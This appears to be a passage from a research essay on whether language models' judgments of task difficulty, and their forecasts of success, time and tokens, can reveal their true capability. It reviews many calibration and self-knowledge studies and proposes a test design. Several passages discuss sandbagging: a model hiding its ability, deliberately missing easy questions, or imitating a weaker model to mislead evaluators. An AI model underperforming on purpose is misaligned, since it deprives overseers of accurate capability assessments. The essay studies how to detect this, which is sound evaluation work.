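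Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that the vote would split about evenly. The method depends on experts who know they are in the minority.

Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, use similar predictions to decide whom to trust. Each person estimates the probability that a statement is true and predicts the average of other people's estimates. The larger the gap between the two numbers, the more weight the person gets. The reasoning is that people with private knowledge know that their beliefs differ from everyone else's.

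Suppose two people each think a false statement is 70% likely to be true and expect others to say 65%, while a third says 10% and expects others to say 60%. The gaps between their own estimates and the ones they expect from others are 5, 5 and 50 points. If each person is weighted by their gap, the third gets five sixths of the weight, and the weighted average is 20%, compared with a simple average of 50%.

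Martinie and colleagues tried this with 459 people and 500 true-or-false statements from school science, at five levels of difficulty. They also pushed the combined forecasts away from 50%, because averages tend to be too cautious. On a 100-point accuracy scale, their method scored 6.2 points higher than a simple average with the same adjustment. The advantage was about 9 points on the hardest statements, and too small on the easiest to rule out chance. The method didn't help with forecasts of college basketball games, apparently because none of the forecasters were experts.

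A large gap doesn't prove expertise, since a crank who knows that everyone disagrees would also get a large weight. The method works on average because, in most crowds, people who knowingly disagree with the rest are more often well informed than confidently wrong. It also depends on honest answers. An expert who wanted to look ignorant could report the probability they expected from others as their own and get a weight of zero.

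*The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy* (Zhang, Jahani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cue that avoids this weakness: how accurately a person predicts other people's predictions. An evaluator can check this against the predictions the others made, whatever the person claims to believe. Experts could still predict badly on purpose, but they would have to think of doing so.

### One judgment can fit two levels of ability

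The bat-and-ball estimates compare people who fell for the trap with people who avoided it. They don't show how people judge difficulty when they are so able that they no longer feel tempted by the wrong answer. In Mata and Almeida's first study, between 22% and 48% of solvers did not report considering another answer. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020), in *The smart intuitor*, argue that people with greater cognitive capacity often get such problems right by intuition, without having to correct a wrong first idea. Meyer doubts this, because many of the supposedly intuitive solutions came from people who had already seen several versions of the problem. But practice would also remove the temptation, and people who no longer felt it would lose a clue that others will be tempted.

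People who see the right answer at once may therefore judge the problem easy, as the curse of knowledge would suggest. Judged difficulty would rise with ability up to the point where people notice the trap and have to work to avoid it, and then fall again. No study seems to have traced this curve, so the last estimate below is invented for illustration:

| Judge | Honest answer | Estimate of others' success |
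|---|---|---|
| Falls for the trap | 10 cents | 92% |
| Notices the trap and works around it | 5 cents | 62% |
| Sees the answer at once | 5 cents | 85% |

An estimate of 88% could then come from someone at either end of the ability scale. Honest answers would show which end, but a highly able person who deliberately wrote "10 cents" would look almost the same as someone who had fallen for the trap. The two-parameter model can't describe such a judgment, because its item curves always rise with ability.

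A second, harder trap item would help, because a weak judge would probably call both items easy, while a judge who found the first one trivial might have to work around the trap in the second and rate it much harder. How far the curve falls at the top also depends on what else the judge knows. A mathematics teacher may see the answer immediately but still give a low estimate of how many people will get it right, having watched many classes write "10 cents".

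## Do capable language models judge difficulty better than weak ones?

People who solve a trap item expect more people to fail it than those who fall for it do, but general knowledge barely affects these estimates. With language models, researchers can have many models judge the same items, from models that fail most of an exam to models that pass nearly all of it. Li and colleagues did this with 21 model configurations, ranging from Llama2-7B, a small open model from 2023, to GPT-5.

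### Estimating what students find hard

The items came from four exams: 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, 793 Cambridge reading-comprehension questions, and 1,338 verbal and 1,385 mathematics questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. Each question's difficulty had been measured on real students. The models saw the correct answers when judging difficulty but not when taking the exams.

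The rank correlation between estimated and actual difficulty for students averaged 0.28 but varied widely by subject, from 0.41 in SAT mathematics to 0.13 in medicine. The more advanced models tended to underestimate how hard questions were and to keep their ratings within a narrow range. They also agreed with one another more than with the students.

Differences between models were large too. The last column below is the AUROC of each model's difficulty ratings as predictions of its own errors.

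| Model | Average accuracy | Rank correlation with student difficulty | AUROC for own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 43% | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87% | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 0.34 | 0.67 |

Li and colleagues conclude that greater scale doesn't reliably improve difficulty judgments, noting that GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1. They don't report the rank correlation between a configuration's average accuracy and the quality of its difficulty judgments, but it can be calculated from their tables. It is 0.86 across all 21 configurations and only 0.17 among the nine with more than 90% accuracy.

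The conclusion about scale fits the strong models but not the whole range. Every configuration whose estimates correlated with student difficulty at 0.35 or more also answered at least 85% of the questions correctly. A model that judged difficulty that well but scored 50% would be unlike any of these 21, which would give an evaluator reason to retest it.

The low correlation for the strong models is very uncertain. With nine models, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.55 to 0.75 would fit the data. The nine also differ by only five points in accuracy, so these exams barely separate them by capability. A harder exam might reveal a relationship that these can't.

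The result also depends on the exam. Among the same nine models, overall accuracy correlates with judgment quality at 0.73 in medicine, 0.44 in SAT verbal questions, −0.22 in the Cambridge questions and −0.41 in SAT mathematics. GPT-5 was the best of all 21 judges in medicine and among the worst in SAT mathematics. With only nine models, one high correlation out of four could easily be luck. Evaluators who want judgments that separate strong models might still try questions that need specialist knowledge before school mathematics.

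Weak models may rate difficulty poorly because they have trouble following the instructions, rather than because they can't judge difficulty. Llama2-7B scored 23% on SAT mathematics, about what guessing among four options would give, and its near-zero correlation could reflect trouble using the rating scale.

The AUROC for a model's own errors separates the strong models much better. It correlates with accuracy at 0.95 across all 21 configurations and at 0.83 among the top nine. But the differences are small and rest on few errors. GPT-5's best result, an AUROC of 0.73 on the Cambridge questions, depends on about 33 wrong answers. A model can also lower its AUROC by deliberately missing questions it rates as easy, which makes it look like a weaker model with poor self-knowledge. Deliberate errors don't affect the comparison with student difficulty.

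### Playing a weaker student

Li and colleagues also asked the models to act as a weak, average or strong student, both when answering questions and when judging their difficulty. The models had to work out what such a student would be like.

Role prompts typically changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher on all four exams when asked to play a weak student than when given no role. These results don't show that models are unable to underperform, because the prompts asked for a role rather than wrong answers, and Taylor and colleagues successfully trained models to imitate weaker ones.

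Asking models to play a given student role improved some models' difficulty estimates and worsened others'. Averaging each model's estimates over all four prompts raised the mean correlation with difficulty for students from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues think averaging cancels out random variation between prompts, and they don't regard the gain as evidence that the models can simulate students. Even with the averaged estimates, judgment quality correlates with accuracy at only about 0.34 among the top nine models.

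Strong models may have the same problem as the students in Tullis and Feder's study, who lost a useful clue to difficulty once they had learned the answers. In medicine, more than 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students. A model that gets nearly every question right can't use its own failures to tell which ones are hard for people.

### Forecasting success on real tasks

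Barkan and colleagues compared how well models in three families forecast their own success, ordering the models in each family by their results on four capability benchmarks. On 1,140 short Python tasks, the more capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at ranking tasks by how likely they were to solve them. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most Claude models still ranked the tasks less accurately than several Llama and GPT models did, so the trend within the Claude family wouldn't help an evaluator compare models from different companies.

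In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, so it could learn from its results. The model could accept or decline each contract, earning $1 for a correct solution and losing $1 for a wrong one. They mixed 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved with 193 that every one had failed, so that each contract had a 50% chance of success. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all. A model that accepted only the contracts it would complete correctly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

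After eight contracts, the models were still forecasting success more than half the time on average, although they had seen that they would fail half the tasks. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts somewhat but became much more selective, accepting about half the contracts by the fifth one. Its profits rose, as did those of the other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5.

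Most of that gain came from declining more contracts, since the models became only slightly better at telling good contracts from bad ones. Each model nearly always accepted a contract when its stated chance of success was above some threshold and declined otherwise. This suggests that the models acted on their stated forecasts when (simulated) money was at stake.

Barkan and colleagues turned off hidden reasoning in their first two experiments. In the third, they used longer tasks, 499 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and let some models reason. Each of the ten models could use up to 70 commands per issue and gave a new forecast after every command.

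The models' forecasts often didn't improve as they gained more information. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. At first they quickly gained confidence on issues they would solve, which made their ranking of the issues more accurate. Later their confidence also gradually rose on issues they would fail, and the ranking became less accurate than it had been at the start. Only four of the ten models ranked the issues significantly better after finishing than after their first command. The models that could reason did no better than the others, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident.

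Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report an even larger error in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, where some agents predicted a 77% success rate but solved 22% of their tasks. The agents' forecasts before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than their reviews of the finished work, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

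### Newer models

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alongside five smaller open models on questions about facts, logic and mathematics. Each model first gave its chance of answering correctly, with an instruction not to solve the problem yet. Kale chose the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the sample. The AUROCs of these early forecasts, with a simple average added, were:

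| Model | Facts | Logic | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Much as in the exam data, the averages rise with size among the small models and then level off. Qwen3-32B, which can run on a single good graphics card, averages about the same as two of 2026's leading commercial models. Newer models have since surpassed those two and may forecast better.

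Within a subject, the strong models were erratic. Claude's early forecasts in mathematics were no better than chance, but its AUROC rose to 0.79 when it judged its answers after giving them. It apparently had to work through a problem to find out whether it could solve it. Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite for agents, perhaps because an answer to a short question is easy to check, while an agent reviewing a long piece of work may be swayed by its own account of what it did.

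Suvarna and colleagues provide a way to check whether average forecasts reveal capability when the score is set aside. They report each model's success rate and its overconfidence on two sets of terminal tasks. Adding the two gives its average forecast:

| Model | Easier set: solved | Easier set: forecast | Harder set: solved | Harder set: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |
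| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |

On the easier set, GLM-5.2's solve rate was 31 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, but its average forecast was only 6 points higher. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with extra training on such tasks, solved more than the original on both sets but gave lower forecasts.

Overconfidence fell as capability rose, but mainly because the stronger models solved more tasks. If every model forecast 80%, overconfidence would fall by one point for each extra point of success, and the forecasts would not show which model was more capable. An evaluator can't trust the success rate of a model that may be hiding its ability, and the forecasts alone are a poor guide to its capability. Forecasts on carefully chosen tasks might do better than these averages, as the 18% and 96% for mlflow-register suggest.

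### Ranking questions by difficulty for oneself

An evaluator can ask for a ranking instead of percentages. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) gave 15 models 250 groups of four multiple-choice questions from MMLU, along with the answers, and asked each model to sort the questions in each group from easiest to hardest for itself. In separate sessions, the models answered the questions one at a time.

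To find the true order, Ezra and colleagues put questions the model answered correctly ahead of those it got wrong, then sorted each group by how many tokens the model used. The score is the share of pairs in the correct order, so guessing gives 50%.

Suppose a model answers questions 1, 2 and 3 correctly with 100, 200 and 300 tokens, and gets question 4 wrong. The true order is 1, 2, 3, 4. If it predicted 1, 4, 2, 3, four of the six pairs are in the right order, and it scores 67%.

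Large models scored around 70% and small ones around 60%. Part of this gap may come from formatting, since small models more often gave rankings in an unusable form, which Ezra and colleagues counted as wrong. Reasoning didn't help. Four reasoning models averaged 68.3% and four comparable models without reasoning averaged 68.7%, even though the reasoning models answered more of the questions correctly (88% against 80%).

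The score also depends less on predicting failure than it seems to. A model that answers 88% of questions correctly will get both questions right in more than three quarters of pairs, so most of its score depends on predicting which answer will take more tokens.

Ezra and colleagues also asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong. One small Llama model chose the capital of France, explaining that it might say Berlin, but answered Paris when asked. Larger models picked more obscure facts, such as the exact value of the gravitational constant, but nearly all of them still answered their own questions correctly. No model asked for something it couldn't work out, such as the prime factors of a very large number, though doing so could have passed the test.

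### Does a model know its own ability better than another model does?

A model can often predict its own failures without any self-knowledge if it has learned which programming tasks are hard for models in general. The contract experiment can't rule this out, because every model in the original group had solved the same tasks and failed the same tasks, so general difficulty was enough to predict the results. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) similarly warns that a single forecast score for all tasks mixes foresight with differences in task difficulty.

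Researchers say a model has privileged access if it has information about its own abilities that other models lack. To test for this, they usually compare the model's predictions of its own results with another model's predictions of them. A model with privileged access should predict its own results better than the other model can from the same evidence.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found that neither of two large models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, had a clear advantage in predicting its own success. They trained each model to predict its own and the other's success on MMLU questions, without showing it the answers either had given. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, while Qwen, after the same training, predicted Llama's with 78.2% accuracy.

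Those two numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly and a forecaster that always predicted success would have been about as accurate. Xiao and colleagues also report results using AUROC, on which such a forecaster would score no better than chance. They trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the right and wrong answers of eight models, including Qwen3-8B, and another copy on Qwen3-8B's answers alone. Both copies could see Qwen3-8B's answers when predicting whether they were correct. The first copy predicted better, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835, so including other models' results in the training was apparently more useful than concentrating on Qwen3-8B's own.

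Records of a model's past attempts help because the model normally has no memory of them. When Xiao and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B five similar questions and how Gemma3-27B had done on them, Qwen's predictions for Gemma became 2.6 points more accurate.

Studies of other kinds of behavior mostly agree. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, but neither predicted its own answers better than the other model did when trained on the same data. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their past behavior and asked them to predict what they would do next. Their predictions correlated with their actual behavior at 0.19, compared with 0.28 for an outside model given the same records. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that a simple classifier given only the model's input did as well as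 the model on several tests that had seemed to show introspection.

But agreement between models could hide real self-knowledge. Suppose models A and B each solve 80 questions out of 100, with 70 solved by both and 10 by neither. A forecaster who knows only B's results can predict that A will solve exactly the questions B solves. This prediction is right on 80 questions (the 70 both solve and the 10 neither solves) and wrong on the 20 where the models differ. Any private knowledge A has would be easiest to see on those 20.

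In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's activations on the same question. The three main models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. On the questions where two models differed, its own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for facts, which was statistically significant in all nine comparisons, but no advantage for mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the factual signal comes from memory retrieval, since it grows stronger in later layers. A model may therefore have some private indication of whether it remembers a fact, but not of whether it can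 solve a mathematics problem.

This signal is in the model's activations, but the model may not use it when it states a forecast. In Kale's experiments, probes on the open models predicted success better than the models' own forecasts did.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found evidence of privileged access in models' written explanations. A model's explanations of its answers helped others predict its behavior more than explanations by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. The finding concerns explanations given after answering, so it may not apply to forecasts made before an attempt.

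An older dispute is about what it would mean if a model predicted its own behavior better than other models could. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behavior and found that they did so better than other models trained on the same data. Song and colleagues replied that models predict similar models well, and that a model is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) says that models do predict themselves better, but that this doesn't prove they observe their own processing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the results on privileged access mixed.

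For an evaluator, the dispute matters more for success forecasts than for estimates of student difficulty. If a success forecast mostly reflects general difficulty, a strong and a weak model may give the same forecast for a task that only one of them can solve, as GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B did when both forecast 88% for token-auth-websocket. Estimating student difficulty requires no self-knowledge, so those estimates can improve with capability even without privileged access.

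Capability makes a clearer difference when models judge finished answers. When Xiao and colleagues showed their two large models the answers, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether each model's answers were correct. Qwen scores about five points higher on MMLU, and the researchers think it judged better because it knew more of the right answers.

Suvarna and colleagues found a similar advantage on terminal tasks. They showed each model 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at the same task, without saying which had passed, and took the attempt the model rated most likely to have passed. On the easier set, a random choice would succeed 42% of the time and a perfect one 85%. GLM-5.2's choices succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 54% for Qwen3.5-9B. Extra training raised Tmax-9B's solve rate on these tasks 13 percentage points above Qwen3.5-9B's, but its choices succeeded only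 55% of the time.

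## Can a model predict the time or tokens a task will take?

Two models that both expect to solve a task may still expect different amounts of work, so an effort forecast could distinguish them when a success forecast doesn't. A solver who sees a short route to the answer expects less work than one who plans to work through cases. In the round-table problem, the short route is to subtract the 48 arrangements in which the two people sit together from the total of 120. A solver who misses it might plan to try the seats one by one and expect a page of working.

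However, a model can predict that a problem will take little work without having the insight to solve it. A model that doesn't account for rotations does the same subtraction with larger numbers, 720 − 240, and gets 480. It would predict an equally short solution.

Models tend to spend more effort on harder tasks. *Fuel Gauge* (2026) reports that models that work with images and text wrote longer reasoning on questions they were less likely to get right. But a model can also spend far more effort than a task needs. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) describes an agent that spends several minutes re-reading a website's files before swapping one icon for another. To forecast its own effort, a model has to predict such habits as well as the task's difficulty.

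### Why seconds are a poor unit

The time a model takes depends on the machine it runs on, which the model can't observe. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives an example in which 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-center chip, 8 seconds over the internet and 20 seconds on a home computer. Some companies also sell the same model at different speeds. A change of hardware can therefore make a good forecast wrong even though the model's capability hasn't changed.

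Garikaparthi asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed them. The tasks ranged from a "hello world" program to an engine for matching text patterns.

| Model | Correlation between forecast and actual time | Median ratio of forecast to actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.55 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| OLMo3-7B | −0.06 | 0.55 |

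GPT-5's forecasts correlated most strongly with the actual times, even though they were typically six times too long. The two small models' forecasts were closer to the actual times but had no significant correlation with them. Garikaparthi thinks the larger models had learned from text how long people would need, and gave those times. Their estimates were also poor after they had finished the tasks. GPT-4o, for example, estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken it 8.

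Reasoning settings also affected these results. When Garikaparthi raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high, its median overestimate fell from 7.8 times to 3.8 times, mainly because the answers took longer. Turning on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode raised its correlation from 0.18 to 0.44, above GPT-4o's. An evaluator who compared models in different modes could mistake a difference in settings for a difference in capability.

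### When the harder task finishes first

Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take them longer. With random pairs they were almost always right, because one task often took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi therefore put together 26 harder pairs, including 11 in which the task labeled harder finished sooner. For example, a task on a medical report, labeled hard, took 15.1 seconds, while a short story, labeled easy, took 22.2 seconds. The tasks labeled harder in these pairs tended to have tightly defined answers, while those labeled easier called for open-ended writing.

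On the 11 misleading pairs, GPT-5 chose correctly twice, GPT-4o six times and each small model five times. Random guessing would get about half right. GPT-5 probably did worse because it could tell which task was harder and assumed that the harder one would take longer. That assumption works on ordinary tasks, where GPT-5's forecasts were the best of the four models.

Eleven pairs is a very small sample. A model that guessed would get two or fewer right 3.3% of the time, so GPT-5's result is suggestive. The difference between the models is less certain. If GPT-5 and one of the small models were equally good, a gap at least this large in the small model's favor would occur about 18% of the time.

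In four of the pairs, the two times differed by less than 8%, and in one of those four the harder task was slightly slower on average. The study also lists only one pair of times for each item, although the task that is faster for one of the four models may be slower for another. To rely on this reversal, an evaluator would need many more pairs with clear gaps in each model's own times.

### Why token totals are hard to forecast

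Tokens and steps (the separate calls an agent makes to its model) are better units for forecasts than seconds, because they don't depend on hardware speed and logs record them exactly. An agent's token total is still hard to predict, because the agent usually re-reads the whole conversation at every step.

Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. An agent that takes 20 steps reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens in total. An agent that takes 40 steps reads 820,000.

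Misjudging the number of steps by a factor of two therefore changes the total number of tokens by a factor of nearly four. Asking models to forecast steps would avoid this larger error, but the main studies so far have asked them to forecast tokens.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as coding agents on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. Before attempting an issue, a model could explore the code and run existing tests, but had to finish with a token estimate instead of a fix. The prompt included a worked example of an estimate.

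The highest correlation between forecast and actual token use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. Correlations rose with each newer Claude Sonnet model, but three models from other companies reached similar levels, and Gemini 3 Pro did much worse. All eight models underestimated their token use, especially their input tokens. GPT-5 underestimated its tokens here but greatly overestimated its time in Garikaparthi's study. The direction of the error evidently depends on the unit, so it is weak evidence of whether a model finds a task hard.

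The forecasts also depended heavily on the prompt. Without the worked example, most models did not follow the instructions consistently, and correlations for the two that did were only 0.12 to 0.21. GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much on forecasting as on the task itself, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much. Estimates made after that much exploration may reflect a partial solution more than a first impression of difficulty.

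Token use varies randomly between runs, which limits how accurate any forecast can be. Bai and colleagues found that two runs of the same model on the same issue could differ up to thirtyfold in tokens, though the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

If a task is equally likely to use 200,000 or 400,000 tokens, even the best single forecast based on those odds will be off by 100,000 tokens on average.

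Evaluators can reduce this problem by comparing each forecast with the average of several runs, as Bai and colleagues did, but they have to pay for the extra runs.

### Do stronger models forecast tokens better?

*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue et al., 2026) compared models' forecasts of their own token use with those of a predictor trained on records of past runs. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4's forecasts before starting a task were off by 152,000 tokens on average. For the same model, the trained predictor was off by 144,000, and always guessing the median of past tasks was off by 179,000. All three errors were large, since the average run used 476,000 tokens. Three of the six models tested forecast their own token use more accurately than the trained predictor did.

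Models were also overconfident in their forecasts. Ouyang and colleagues asked for a range that should contain the actual total 90% of the time. In repeated runs of 48 tasks from four benchmarks, GPT-5.4's ranges contained it only 52.7% of the time. The trained predictor's ranges contained it 82.0% of the time and were about twice as wide.

Their results also allow a comparison between strong and weak models. The raw errors seem to separate them, since Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, was off by 265,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified. But its token use also varied more, so guessing its past median would have been off by 302,000. The last two columns below show how much smaller each model's error was than the error from guessing its median:

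| Model | SWE-bench issues solved | Error reduction on SWE-bench | Average reduction on four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 15% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34% | 16% | 21% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30% | 22% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11% | 12% | 17% |

Llama forecast slightly worse than the others, but it solved less than a third as many issues as GPT-5.4. Among the other five models, forecasting skill shows no relation to the number of issues solved. Qwen solved the fewest of the five but forecast best. The top three ran at their lowest reasoning settings and could probably have solved more, which would make forecasting skill look even less useful as a measure of capability.

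Part of the reason may be that answer length depends largely on the question. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) used a probe on a small model to predict how many tokens other models would write. On one coding benchmark, the probe explained 75% of the variation in length that the models shared, but only 41% of the variation in how they differed. A weak model that has learned which questions need long answers can therefore predict length quite well without solving them.

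The size of a forecast is no clearer a guide to capability than its accuracy. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per issue than GPT-5. The models ranked much the same by token use on the 230 issues that all eight solved. Much of the extra use came from repeatedly opening and editing the same files. A high forecast may therefore accurately reflect wasteful habits, which a capable model can also have.

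A model's activations may contain a better forecast than its stated one. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to estimate the length of an answer. On ordinary text, the probes' error was 12% to 43% smaller than a statistical baseline's. When a model wrote "Wait", which often marks a change in its reasoning, the predicted length rose by more than 70 tokens on average. The probes worked better once a model had started writing than from the prompt alone, so a forecast made in advance couldn't use some of what they detected.

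### How long would it take a person?

An evaluator can instead ask a model how long a person would need. Like students' past results, those times are beyond the model's control.

The time a task takes people is also closely related to its difficulty for models. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model from item response theory to the results of many AI systems on several benchmarks, then compared the estimated difficulties with human completion times for 170 tasks collected by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, which explained 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty meant a task took people 2.26 times as long.

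If tasks with a difficulty of 0 take people 10 minutes, tasks with a difficulty of 3 take about 10 × 2.26³ = 115 minutes.

Such an increase lowers a model's success rate more when discrimination is higher. Suppose a model solves one task half the time, and a second task takes people 2.26 times as long. With the discrimination of 1.10 that Liu and colleagues report for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, the model would solve the second task 25% of the time. With the 3.92 they report for the METR tasks, the model would solve it 2% of the time.

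The fit is close partly because the tasks range so widely, from single computer actions to research engineering. Human time may not be able to rank tasks of similar length.

Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to estimate human times from task descriptions, with a few reference points in the prompt. For SWE-bench Verified, where people had sorted the issues into four time bands, both models' estimates fell within a narrow range and separated the longer bands poorly. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges with recorded human solving times, both put the tasks in roughly the right order but overestimated the times.

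Predictions based on the fitted difficulties did better. On Cybench, 92.3% of them were between half and twice the actual time, although the method never used the task descriptions. It does need the results of many models on each task, and Liu and colleagues left out the challenges that no model had solved.

Human time estimates are a weak proxy for a model's own effort. On SWE-bench Verified, Bai and colleagues found a modest rank correlation (Kendall's tau of 0.32) between human time ratings and the tokens that agents used. About 11% of the issues rated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average issue rated at under 15 minutes.

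A model's estimates of how long tasks take humans could still reveal its capability if stronger models estimate more accurately. Liu and colleagues tested only two models, both strong, so their results can't show whether weaker models would be less accurate.

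## How could an item that scores difficulty judgments be built?

No published test seems to measure a model's capability from its difficulty judgments. The test proposed here combines established parts: field-tested exam questions, trap problems, a statistical model from questionnaire research, and the usual checks for choosing test items.

### Choosing whose difficulty to ask about

A model can be right or wrong about difficulty only if the question names a group of people. The evaluator might measure what share of final-year secondary-school students can solve a problem in five minutes without a calculator, then ask the model to estimate that share. A field test with 300 students would be enough. If 32% of them solve the problem, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, which is small compared with a 30-point gap between judges' estimates.

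Measuring the share also shows whether a trap catches people. The items have to be new, because famous ones are discussed in language models' training data. A model could report that most people miss the bat-and-ball problem without being able to detect such a trap on its own.

### Traps, bluffs and matched pairs

The bat-and-ball problem is a trap, an item that looks easier than it is. People who fall for it predict a higher success rate than people who notice the trap. But if a test contains only traps, a model that calls everything easy will look weak and one that calls everything hard will look able. The evaluator therefore also needs bluffs, items that look harder than they are. An able judge should expect many people to solve a bluff, while a weak judge should expect few.

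Medical exams contain possible items of both kinds. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 hundreds of licensing questions with their measured difficulty and asked it to describe what makes some harder than others. One hard question is about a woman who barely responds after binge drinking. She seems to need a breathing tube, but her gag reflex is intact, and the right answer is fluids. One easy question lists chest pain that eases when the patient leans forward, fever, distant heart sounds and an abnormal heart tracing. A layperson may find the list daunting, but every finding points to the pericardium, the sac around the heart.

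Claude's descriptions gave little weight to a question's length, its number of options or the presence of images, so an evaluator could use these features to make an easy item look hard. But the descriptions are only a source of ideas. When Xiong and colleagues gave them to other models as guidance, the models didn't consistently get better at ranking new questions by difficulty, and all five commercial models got slightly worse. Nobody has tested whether weak models misjudge these two questions in opposite directions.

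Matched pairs help isolate the trap. Frederick provides one in the bat-and-ball and banana-and-bagel problems. The round-table problem can be paired with a version in which the six people sit on a bench and 480 is the correct answer. A judge who remembers that rotations count only once should expect fewer people to solve the table version, while a judge who forgets should give both versions about the same estimate. Since the two versions share a topic and most of their wording, a large difference between the estimates would be hard to explain by anything but the trap.

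### A model of one judgment

A simple equation for a judge's estimate of how many people will solve an item is

*J* = μ + λθ + *s* + ε

*J* is the estimate in percentage points, and θ is the judge's ability, as in item response theory. The other terms are:

- μ, the estimate to expect for this item from a judge with an ability of 0 and no particular habit;
- λ, the item's judgment discrimination, which is the number of points by which the estimate changes for each unit of ability;
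- *s*, the judge's general habit of giving high or low estimates, which is the same for every item;
- ε, everything else, including random variation between attempts.

Unlike discrimination in the two-parameter model, λ can usefully be negative. It is negative for a trap, positive for a bluff, and zero for an item that able and weak judges rate alike. If every judge estimated an item's difficulty correctly, its λ would be zero, so even accurate judgments of an item may provide no information about the judges' ability.

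In Frederick's data, people who gave the wrong answer of 10 cents expected 92% of others to solve the bat-and-ball problem, while people who solved it expected 62%. If these groups have abilities of −1 and +1, a linear model gives an expected percentage of 77 at ability 0 (μ = 77), which falls by 15 points for each unit of ability (λ = −15).

How much a single estimate reveals depends on the spread within each group, which Frederick didn't report.

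Suppose the estimates in both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 20 points, so the averages lie 1.5 standard deviations apart. Someone in the 10-cent group is then about 2.7 times as likely as a solver to give an estimate of 90%, because the likelihood ratio is exp([(90 − 62)² − (90 − 92)²] / (2 × 20²)) = exp(0.975). An evaluator who started with even odds would put the chance that the person is in the 10-cent group at 73%.

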